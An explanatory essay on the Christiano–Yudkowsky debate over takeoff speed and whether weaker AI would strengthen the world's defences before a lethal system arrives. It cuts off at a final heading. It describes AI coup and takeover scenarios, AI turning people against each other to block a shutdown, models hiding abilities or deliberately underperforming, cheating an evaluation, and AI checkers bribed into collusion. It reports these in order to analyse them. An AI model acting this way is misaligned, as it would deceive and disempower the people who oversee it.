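# Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether earlier AI would improve the world's defences against misaligned AI

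## What the dispute is about and what both men accept

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are American researchers in AI safety, which studies how advanced AI could cause great harm and how to prevent it. Both think that a powerful AI system could permanently take control of the future from humanity. They disagree about the period just before that becomes possible, particularly whether the weaker AI systems of that period would leave the world better able to defend itself.

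Christiano founded and runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Before that he led alignment work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he has also headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the foundation's notice he is only a non-voting observer there. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has been warning about AI for some two decades.

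Christiano expects that AI systems too weak to overpower humanity will already have sped up research, including research on AI safety, and used up many of the opportunities a hostile system would need. He thinks this leaves a serious risk, but also a lot of room to reduce it. Yudkowsky expects those earlier systems to change little that matters before a lethal one arrives. He thinks humanity must then get the lethal one right at the first attempt, and has made almost no progress towards knowing how.

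### Alignment and takeoff

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A misaligned AI (Christiano often writes "unaligned") pursues something else. Alignment is difficult partly because developers don't write the goals in by hand. Instead, a training program repeatedly has the system produce some output, scores it, and adjusts the system's internal numbers towards whatever would have scored better. The score depends on what the system does, regardless of why it does it.

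Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that this is a serious problem. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, grants that at some level of ability a very wide range of motives would produce good scores, because scoring well is how an AI keeps its influence over the world. A system that wants to help people could then give the same answers throughout training as one that wants something quite different and is waiting to act on it. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This makes good test results less reliable, though it falls far short of plotting.

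Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. MIRI's index of the two men's 2021 conversations summarises both positions. On the "soft takeoff" view, which it attributes to Christiano, the essential technology already existed in systems such as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Developers would scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades, and its impact would grow gradually and predictably. On Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" view, nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Once somebody did, AGI would probably come as a surprise and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for such rapid growth through self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version finds the next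 improvement sooner, and so on.

The label "soft" is slightly misleading, because it refers to the smoothness of the curve, and a smooth curve can still be extremely steep towards the end. Christiano does not expect the last stretch to take decades.

### The order of the texts

Christiano set out his case in the essay "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in 2021. On 14 and 15 September, he criticised the essay and then debated Christiano live in a chatroom discussion, which MIRI later published in deliberately raw form. The two continued from 20 to 24 September, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and finished with an exchange from 19 October to 27 November that covered near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence.

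On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Christiano responded on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which consists mainly of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

In 2021 Yudkowsky was replying to the 2018 essay and to whatever Christiano had just typed, so his remarks from that year are not rebuttals of Christiano's 2022 list. Some of the same arguments come up again in the list, and his earlier replies still bear on those. Christiano describes his disagreements as mostly "stated without argument", so readers often have to go back to the essay and the conversations for his reasons.

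Yudkowsky commented under the 2022 list, but on another subject. One commenter mentioned having privately written a similar list of disagreements after "AGI Ruin" came out. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private, and said that people who think they have solutions should talk. He later added that he worried those who kept quiet were expecting social pushback from others besides him. He did not reply point by point to Christiano's 27 disagreements in that discussion.

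### How likely each man thinks disaster is

In 2022 the two disagreed widely about the level of risk. In a comment under his own list, Christiano put the risk of humanity losing control through misaligned AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and thought extinction somewhat less likely. He chose the higher number as a contrast that reflected the tone of "AGI Ruin", and it is not an estimate by Yudkowsky.

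Christiano's language has since become much more urgent. On 9 September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw "a meaningful risk" of AI's abilities growing so fast that they cause "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. In November he went further, saying that for many people an accident involving AI may be the most probable cause of death. The remark made the headline of a Polish news report, Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026). Taken literally, it ranks AI above heart disease and cancer for those people. It does not imply a probability above one half, since the most likely of many causes can still be fairly unlikely.

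Christiano also told Patel that month that, on the current trajectory and without any slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is an estimate of what AI will be able to do. Whether such a system would do it depends on alignment, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Multiplying the two figures wouldn't give the chance of catastrophe, because a slowdown could change the first, and the odds of control could be better than the second if several approaches were combined or AI systems found a solution themselves.

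The 1 in 3 estimate does show how far his sense of timing has moved. In another comment under the 2022 list, he guessed that a "singularity", roughly the point where AI transforms the world beyond recognition, had about a 15% chance of happening by 2030 and about a 40% chance by 2040. He defined the event differently in 2022 and 2026, but a 1 in 3 chance within twelve months is a very different outlook from a 15% chance within eight years.

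Yudkowsky tends to state his view in words rather than numbers. According to MIRI, in September 2021 he thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that success would need a "positive model violation", meaning that the world would have to differ from his understanding of it in humanity's favour. He called this a "miracle", a term MIRI describes as hyperbolic. His plainest later statement is the title of the book he published with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. He also remained sceptical of the idea of AI systems solving alignment for their makers. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments copied in April 2025, he suggests that one such proposal "fails on the first step".

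So Christiano's view of how soon the danger will come has moved closer to Yudkowsky's. They still disagree strongly about whether it is survivable, and Christiano took a board seat because he believed OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly.

### The common ground

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* opens with 19 points on which Christiano says he and Yudkowsky agree. Yudkowsky did not sign the list, but his recorded views on several of the points are at least as pessimistic. In September 2021, for example, he predicted that governments would not prepare for AI's effects, coordinate around them or otherwise deal with them competently.

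Both men accept that it is too late to act once a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI exists. Christiano writes that if such systems were running "on a server farm somewhere", humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. He specifies a server farm because people often suppose that an AI without a body or weapons can be contained by the building it sits in. He was still arguing against this in 2026, when he told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

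They also agree that an AI catastrophe could be abrupt. Christiano sees a good chance of a "coup" in which AI systems permanently disempower humans, who have little opportunity to resist. He complains that people keep replacing this scenario with less dramatic ones that fit better with what they already believe. One is that the danger begins when armies hand their weapons over to AI. Christiano allows that this could speed up a coup. But he estimates that less than a year separates a world where AI does only research and development from one where it controls everything, including killer robots, which would mean that keeping AI away from weapons delays a coup by only months.

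His Toronto lectures suggest how resistance could fail even when people have some warning. According to Gibbs, he said that an AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or technology company abusing AI, and that doubt would make it harder for the authorities to act.

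Christiano thinks the obvious solution, not building such systems, is a difficult policy problem. It would take cooperation between rival states of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were unmistakable and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of responding well to a new problem with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He still argued in November 2026 that AI companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China might steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

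Both men also accept that people may not be able to solve alignment the way they usually solve technical problems, by trying things and fixing what breaks. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force a solution until it is too late. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time a failure would be irreversible. He rejects the further claim that people can learn nothing about that try from earlier experiments and failures, and much of the dispute is about that claim.

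### How little time a defence would have

Christiano's hopes depend on what AI does for the world before it becomes able to take over, so the length of that period matters a great deal, and he expects it to be short. He thinks the wider intellectual world badly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to creating an "unrecognizably transformed world". He expects this to take years rather than decades, and thinks there is a real chance it will take only months.

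An invented example shows how this affects his case. Suppose AI doubles the pace of safety research from the moment it starts to have a large impact. If the transformation takes four years, researchers complete what would have taken eight years at the old pace. If it takes six months, they complete only one year's worth, and the systems they are trying to make safe are also improving faster. A greater speed-up would help, but defences protect people only once they are in use. Companies must install the better software and legislatures must pass the laws, and faster research only partly shortens those delays.

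The possibility of an abrupt coup tightens the limit further. If an attack unfolded slowly, defenders could see what failed and repair it, but an abrupt coup would leave little opportunity for resistance, so they would have only the defences they had already put in place.

They may also have to put it in place without general agreement that they need it. Christiano accepts that there will probably be no strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until such systems already pose a meaningful risk to humanity's survival each year. His hopes therefore depend on earlier AI providing much of its protection while many of the people who would need to adopt the results still doubt the danger.

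## Whether weaker AI would change the world before dangerous AI arrives

Earlier AI can leave the world better defended only if it has a large effect before a lethal system arrives. Christiano proposed a test for this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", where he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and in 2021 he put actual growth at 3 to 4%. His test therefore requires the economy to grow roughly five times as fast as usual for several years before the first one-year doubling.

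In the log of their September 2021 discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly falls over dead. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He added that even if one did, everyone would still die. This is a fair caution about what the test can settle, because a four-year doubling would mean that people had time and powerful tools, but they could still waste both.

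### The crossover argument

Christiano divides progress in AI into the contribution from human researchers and the contribution from AI systems, which is tiny at first but grows faster. At the crossover point the two are equal, and since the humans are still working, progress runs at about twice its old speed. It doesn't run at a thousand times the old speed, because an AI capable of that would have reached the crossover point earlier, when it was only as fast as the humans.

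In Christiano's numerical example, the output of AI systems doubles once a year while humans drive progress. Once AI drives progress instead, the next doubling takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, then six weeks, and so on. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... approaches 12 months but never exceeds it. The first five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take about eleven and a half months. In theory, all later doublings fit into the remaining eleven days, though physical limits would break the pattern before then. So even his "slow" takeoff lasts only about a year once AI has caught up with humans. He adds an earlier period, when AI already does a noticeable share of the research.

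Christiano applied the same reasoning to foom. He said that if some system could foom in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could foom in a month, and the earlier system would have foomed first.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the quantities involved. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task needs as methods improve. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be nice to know but didn't see why it would matter.

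*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* applies the argument to Yudkowsky's stories of doom, in which an AI invents nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) and overwhelms everyone with it. Christiano thinks that by the time such an AI exists, other AI systems will either have radically advanced human research or have killed people in more boring ways. He also denies that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold. He expects AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it, and he sees little reason to expect them to become extremely fast at improving themselves before they are superhuman at anything else.

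### Why similar technology might have very different effects

Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful AI will have slightly worse predecessors, but denies that slightly worse technology must have only slightly smaller effects. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

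In his essay, Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise much more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution adds a modest number of genes at a time, and that a modest number turned an animal adapted to chimp problems into one that could eventually build nuclear plants. Small changes in design can therefore produce an enormous gain in generality, he argued, whatever evolution was selecting for.

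Such a step exists somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, but it doesn't follow that AI developers will reach it only after a long run of nearly useless systems. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, follows a path somewhat more like the one Christiano describes.

Yudkowsky's second reply is about regulation. He said that designing a vaccine takes a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Similarly, AI can't help build houses where building them is illegal. He expected weaker AI to have little effect until some system is strong enough to get around the bureaucracy altogether. Christiano thought this improbable as a prediction for the whole world, and listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as things AI could improve. Cotra added that software research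 and logistics mostly don't need a regulator's permission or a customer's approval. The regulation argument also makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test, because it implies that AI might earn very little even when it is close to lethal.

A third possibility is that the lethal system is a prototype developed outside the main area of investment. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a prototype of this kind, since most of the money spent on vehicles went to other machines. This possibility would count against Christiano's view. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that his view has a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-changing AI must run through the crowded, heavily funded mainstream.

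Yudkowsky's counterexample was EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to play Atari video games with unusually little practice, by one estimate about a quarter of what its predecessor needed. Christiano was only mildly surprised, because few people had been working on that problem. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, troubled him more. He read the original paper as showing roughly a 100-fold reduction in the computing power needed for English-to-German translation, and in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky he counted this as evidence against his own view. He still expected such jumps to shrink as the field grew.

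In his last reply, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. It would act only once it was very certain of hiding everything. Perhaps only hours of development would separate these two stages, and the operators would see good behaviour right up to the end. Christiano objects that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive-looking things, so training selects hard against a system that holds back.

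I think the two claims conflict only partly. A system that deliberately writes poor code will score badly, and training will push it towards writing better code. But no developer rewards a system for showing that it could deceive the company undetected, so training puts much less pressure on the system to reveal that ability. Researchers have since observed language models deliberately underperforming in some tests. Hidden ability is therefore a real possibility, but these results don't show how much of it would stay hidden through ordinary training.

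### The reactor, and where the two men part

In his essay, Christiano says that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. At a factor of 0.999, one starting neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation and about 0.998 in the one after. The total over all generations is 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, and then the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the total has no limit. Each generation is a thousandth bigger than the last, so the neutron count grows to about 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 generations and about 22,000 times after 10,000.

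A nuclear reactor just below the threshold for a runaway chain reaction would look almost identical on paper to one just above it. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, progress peters out, but a small change in design could raise that average above one and make progress accelerate.

Christiano called threshold models of this sort "bonkers" in the 2021 log and said he would love to bet against them. When a reader raised the similar case of boiling water, he replied that his own models also have a phase change, from exponential growth to something faster. But he expects progress to be only about twice as fast when AI is doing most of the work, and to accelerate from there.

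The arithmetic gives Christiano some support. Just above the threshold, a nuclear chain reaction grows by only a thousandth per generation. It is quick in a reactor because the generations are so short. If one round of AI improvement took a week, a factor of 1.001 would need about nineteen years to make the rounds 2.7 times as productive. So Yudkowsky's argument also needs very short rounds, or a factor well above 1. He has reasons to expect this. A company that sees an exciting result can use ten times the computing power, and a digital mind could run some of its thoughts thousands of times faster than a person. But his argument depends on these further assumptions, which don't follow from crossing the threshold.

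Cotra came closest to identifying the crux on 21 September. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that an AI able to foom in two years will be possible before one able to foom in two hours, but they disagree about whether it will come more than two years earlier. A gap that long would give the slow foom time to finish first; otherwise the fast one could overtake it.

Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to foom might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that pace an AI that needed two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needed two hours. Existing systems would never foom however long they ran, so Cotra suggested looking at when the time needed first becomes finite. Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight from infinite to fairly short, while Christiano expects it to be long at first and then shrink. Christiano said this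 was probably the main disagreement.

In the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, AI takes over improving AI without having had any earlier effect on the physical economy, and the explosion happens in software before factories can respond. He conceded that this scenario was coherent, though he thought it unlikely. If it happened, the four-year doubling would never come, and people would get little more than the 12 months of his halving series.

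### The record since 2021

Both men expected most near-term trends to continue, which made bets hard to find. Their clearest bet was on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems. In comments under the 2021 log, Christiano put the chance at under 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at some past contest papers. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

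In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone, or four to one using Christiano's first estimate. But a single bet is limited evidence, and this one tested how suddenly an ability can arrive, not whether economic change comes first. Christiano had said in the same exchange that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

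A second mathematical test bears more directly on the order of events. Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky thought that order would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano replied that it wouldn't be so surprising, because 7% growth would come fairly late. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026, when world growth was still well short of 7%. This again favours Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because he had himself worried that the problem might suit AI systems still far from general intelligence.

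Investment in AI has so far grown more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. In 2021 Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year, and expected investment to reach trillions before dangerous AI arrived, probably with revenues in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected bureaucracy to block the profits needed to attract that much investment. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. But the first four companies alone planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's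 *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

The income is less impressive so far, and the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Even so, Yudkowsky's model did badly here. The key assumption, that well-funded developers would build the leading systems, has also held so far. The leading systems of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are some of the best-funded developers in the world. The assumption could still fail at the last step, the one Yudkowsky cares about.

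Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. In 2021 he thought it was selling them at about ten times cost, and he predicted that competitors would erode the markup in the coming years. Nvidia's accounts show that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, rose from about 65% in the financial year ending January 2022 to 75% in the year ending January 2025. Across the whole company, the average price therefore rose from just under three times cost to four times. Yudkowsky made no forecast, so he gets no credit for this. But Nvidia's competitors didn't catch up quickly, and Christiano's view relies on that happening when a lead is worth a lot of money.

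Growth in the wider economy looks much more ordinary than the investment figures. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). At that rate, output doubles in about sixteen years. Some of this growth comes from building data centres, which reflects spending on AI rather than AI's effect on the rest of the economy. Output per hour is a better guide to that effect, and it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026).

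Christiano said that a clear sign of the world Yudkowsky expects would be AI that ought to be able to run a factory that builds factories, but has only very mild economic effects. Nobody has yet shown that AI can run such a factory. But a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while productivity grows at 2.1% is a milder case of the same mismatch between capability and economic effect.

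Inside the AI companies, progress looks more like the approach to Christiano's crossover point. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Christiano's marker in 2021 was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. METR's estimate is close to that but narrower, because it covers one company and one kind of task, and some of the speed-up has other causes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

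This is still awkward for Yudkowsky. When Christiano spoke in 2021 of AI doing all of the research on AI, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, but AI already does a large part of that research.

It poses a different problem for Christiano. His series says that after the first doubling of speed the next ones come quickly, and the economy has barely started on its own four-year doubling. If the superintelligence he now thinks could arrive within a year does so, and soon transforms the economy, world output won't have had time to double over four years first, and his 2018 prediction will have failed. He partly allowed for this in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky that if everything broke down as early as 2025, some important assumptions behind the prediction would have been wrong and he wouldn't place much confidence in it.

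## Whether earlier AI could help with alignment and defence

Even if the economy barely changes before a lethal AI arrives, earlier AI could still protect people by doing a few important jobs. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* mentions advancing alignment research, using up the "free energy" a hostile AI would need, and demonstrating the risk convincingly. Yudkowsky doubts that any AI could do enough of this work while it is still weak enough to be safe.

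### Speeding up alignment research

Much research consists of proposing ideas, finding their flaws and suggesting fixes. Christiano expects AI to do all of this in a small way well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time AI can double that pace, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI could. But he argues that self-improvement won't simply make AI lethally dangerous while alignment research falls behind, because AI will be speeding up that research too.

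Speeding up alignment research and AI development equally isn't enough, though. Suppose that without help from AI, lethal AI is eight years away and a solution to alignment is ten. If AI doubles the speed of both, lethal AI arrives in four years and the solution in five, which is still too late. AI would have to speed up alignment research at least 1.25 times as much as it speeds up progress toward lethal AI.

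A critical review of Christiano's list, written for the LessWrong forum's review of its 2022 posts, gives a reason to expect the opposite. Developers can often state the goal of ordinary AI research precisely, which makes training data easy to produce, but the goal of alignment research may be much harder to state. The reviewer adds that an AI trained where data is plentiful could hide its ability and deliberately fail where data is scarce.

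Christiano also withdrew a stronger claim from his list, that AI's speed and low cost would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before AI had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter doubted this, and Christiano agreed that it was incorrect. He still thought such systems might contribute a lot compared with people, but that people would have different strengths and plenty left to add. The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up alignment. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI can't make the whole job go more than ten times faster.

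Christiano responds to the difficulty of stating the goal by arguing that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. He says that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that a colleague can follow in a week. The reviewer agrees that this is true and relevant, and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge it, but sees major obstacles to making such checks foolproof.

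One obstacle is that the AI might manipulate whoever checks its work. Yudkowsky expects an AI strong enough to save the world to be very good at manipulation, so he sees little point in having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Christiano thinks AI could easily become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulation. He expects developers to train AI mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies collaborate, whereas an AI trying to win a debate would often work alone. He also suspects, very weakly, that AI is naturally better suited to research than to manipulation, because research is so unlike anything humans evolved to do.

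Some persuasive ability has come early. Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short debates with another person or with GPT-4, a 2023 model far below the level of a professional researcher. When GPT-4 had basic personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Shifting a stranger's opinion is much easier than deceiving researchers who are looking for deception, but the result still makes it riskier to rely on research ability arriving first.

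### Using up free energy

Free energy is Christiano's term for unused opportunities that a misaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively. One example, which isn't on his list, is an undiscovered flaw in a program that runs on a million servers. A hostile AI that finds the flaw first could take over those servers and use them to run copies of itself that look for more flaws. If an aligned AI finds it first and 95% of the owners install the fix, the hostile AI can take over only 50,000 servers, even if nobody has found or fought it.

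Installing a fix can take longer than finding the flaw. In 2017 attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit agency, through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. They took personal data on about 147 million people.

Christiano had already asked when aligned AI could keep up with a misaligned rival. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers the idea that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one. By influence he means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful for many different goals. If people and their aligned AI systems controlled 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controlled 1%, the people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AI, and copy its strategy. Each group should then do as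 well as the misaligned AI on average, so people should expect to keep 99% of the influence. They could do better by cooperating to shut it down.

This requires people to start with most of the resources, and their AI systems to be aligned and about as capable as the rival. Christiano lists many ways it could fail. Making an AI safe might make it slower or weaker. People need air, food and a habitable planet, so a rival can threaten them in ways they can't usefully copy. The rival may also be more willing to take reckless risks, or better at persuading people than they are at persuading it. In the comments he adds that some people may hand their resources to a misaligned AI because they think it's a good idea at the time.

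The researcher Wei Dai argued that an aligned AI that defers to people may also defer to their mistakes, and that people can't copy a misaligned AI's strategy if it is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would act on a broad wish, such as gaining flexible influence and leaving people in control of it, without waiting for detailed instructions. It would also know as much as its rival about which resources were useful. That may answer the problem of subtlety, but people would have to trust the AI with strategies they couldn't follow.

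A commenter on Christiano's 2022 list described opportunities that aligned AI would probably leave unused even if it could exploit them:

- People might not trust it enough, for example to secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself.
- Using the opportunity might break laws or norms. A defence against self-replicating machines might consist of other self-replicating machines, which would harm wildlife and cross national borders.
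- The hostile AI might want something no human wants, such as removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere. People would then have to prevent this rather than do it first, and prevention could be far harder.

Repairing software mostly avoids these problems, so it is one of the better examples for Christiano's argument. In other areas, the third point damages his argument most, because copying a rival's strategy doesn't help when the rival is trying to destroy something people need.

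### Yudkowsky's dilemma

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous than having AI design nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. Ngo thought solving intellectual problems might be safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output affects the world, and that the danger comes from how powerfully the AI must think to produce it. He compared such an AI to a system trained to drive red cars, which will almost inevitably be able to drive blue ones too.

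*AGI Ruin* contains a more general argument against using earlier AI for protection. It has four premises:

- **Need:** The AI must do something that people can't currently do for themselves.
- **Danger:** An AI able to do that could also kill everyone if it were misaligned.
- **Checking:** People can't tell from its output whether the consequences will be good.
- **Competition:** Sticking to weaker, safer AI doesn't help, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one.

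Yudkowsky observes that a sponge is very safe, but having one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Together, the four premises imply that no AI is both useful enough and safe enough. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though that alone wouldn't make people safe.

### Work that people could do, but too slowly

The need premise leaves out work that people know how to do but can't do in time, such as proving that software is secure. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, so hardly anybody does such work for ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the company's model, Claude, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it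 had found.

These proofs also count against the checking premise. A computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to check that the proof covers what they care about, and the guarantees are narrow. One proof shows that test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and their input stays below a set size. The 123 libraries are also a tiny share of the world's software.

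Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2021. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, building an AI to find the proof would be a plausible route. He thought an AI might find it by combining very many shallow patterns, without reasoning as deeply as human mathematicians. But he knew of no theorem that would save the world. The software proofs don't supply one, although they do remove some of the easy opportunities a misaligned AI could exploit.

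### Alignment research without a proof

Most alignment research can't be checked like this. Researchers usually want to know whether a training method makes a system behave well, including in situations nobody has tested.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tried AI on one such problem, how to train a strong model using only judgements from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If those two models got 60% and 80% of the questions right, closing half the gap would mean getting 70% right.

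Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% after five more days and cost about $18,000. This is strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research without being able to overpower humanity.

The checks gave more mixed results. Claude's best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on new programming problems. Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems and found no statistically significant improvement. Some copies also found ways to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model use that answer and ignored the weak model. Researchers caught this, but they had correct answers to compare against and understood what the method was supposed to do.

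The failure to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4 is a mild version of Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try, when a method tested on safe systems has to work on a dangerous one. *AGI Ruin* adds that some problems may not appear until AI is dangerous. If deceptive behaviour appears about as early as the typical problem, then about half of the problems appear after it, and researchers can't count on having seen those in weaker systems. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems.

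AI can also help check models for hidden faults. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave an AI investigator a model in which they had planted a hidden fault. A single investigation found the fault 13% of the time, and combining the results of many raised this to 42%. Nobody knows in advance whether a real model has a fault, and at these rates, failing to find one would be little evidence that there is none.

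Yudkowsky doubts that AI checkers will stay reliable as they become more capable. In one example, an AI that wants staples designs a nanotechnology system and an AI that wants paperclips checks it. The designer could promise the checker half the universe for approving the design. Christiano thinks realistic proposals needn't rely on what the checker wants, because developers can use training to select systems that raise compelling objections to other systems' work. The critical reviewer replies that such a checker might compete honestly almost every time and then behave differently at a critical moment. Training would correct it only afterwards, when the harm might be irreversible.

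Another hope is to break a large piece of work into steps small enough for people to check separately. The reviewer objects that this suits formal proofs better than most reasoning. A long informal argument may use ideas the reader has to learn along the way, and nobody can learn them from a single step.

The checking premise looks too strong for proofs and well-scored experiments, but it is much more plausible for the most important judgement, which is whether a new, more powerful system is safe to run.

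### How dangerous useful AI already is

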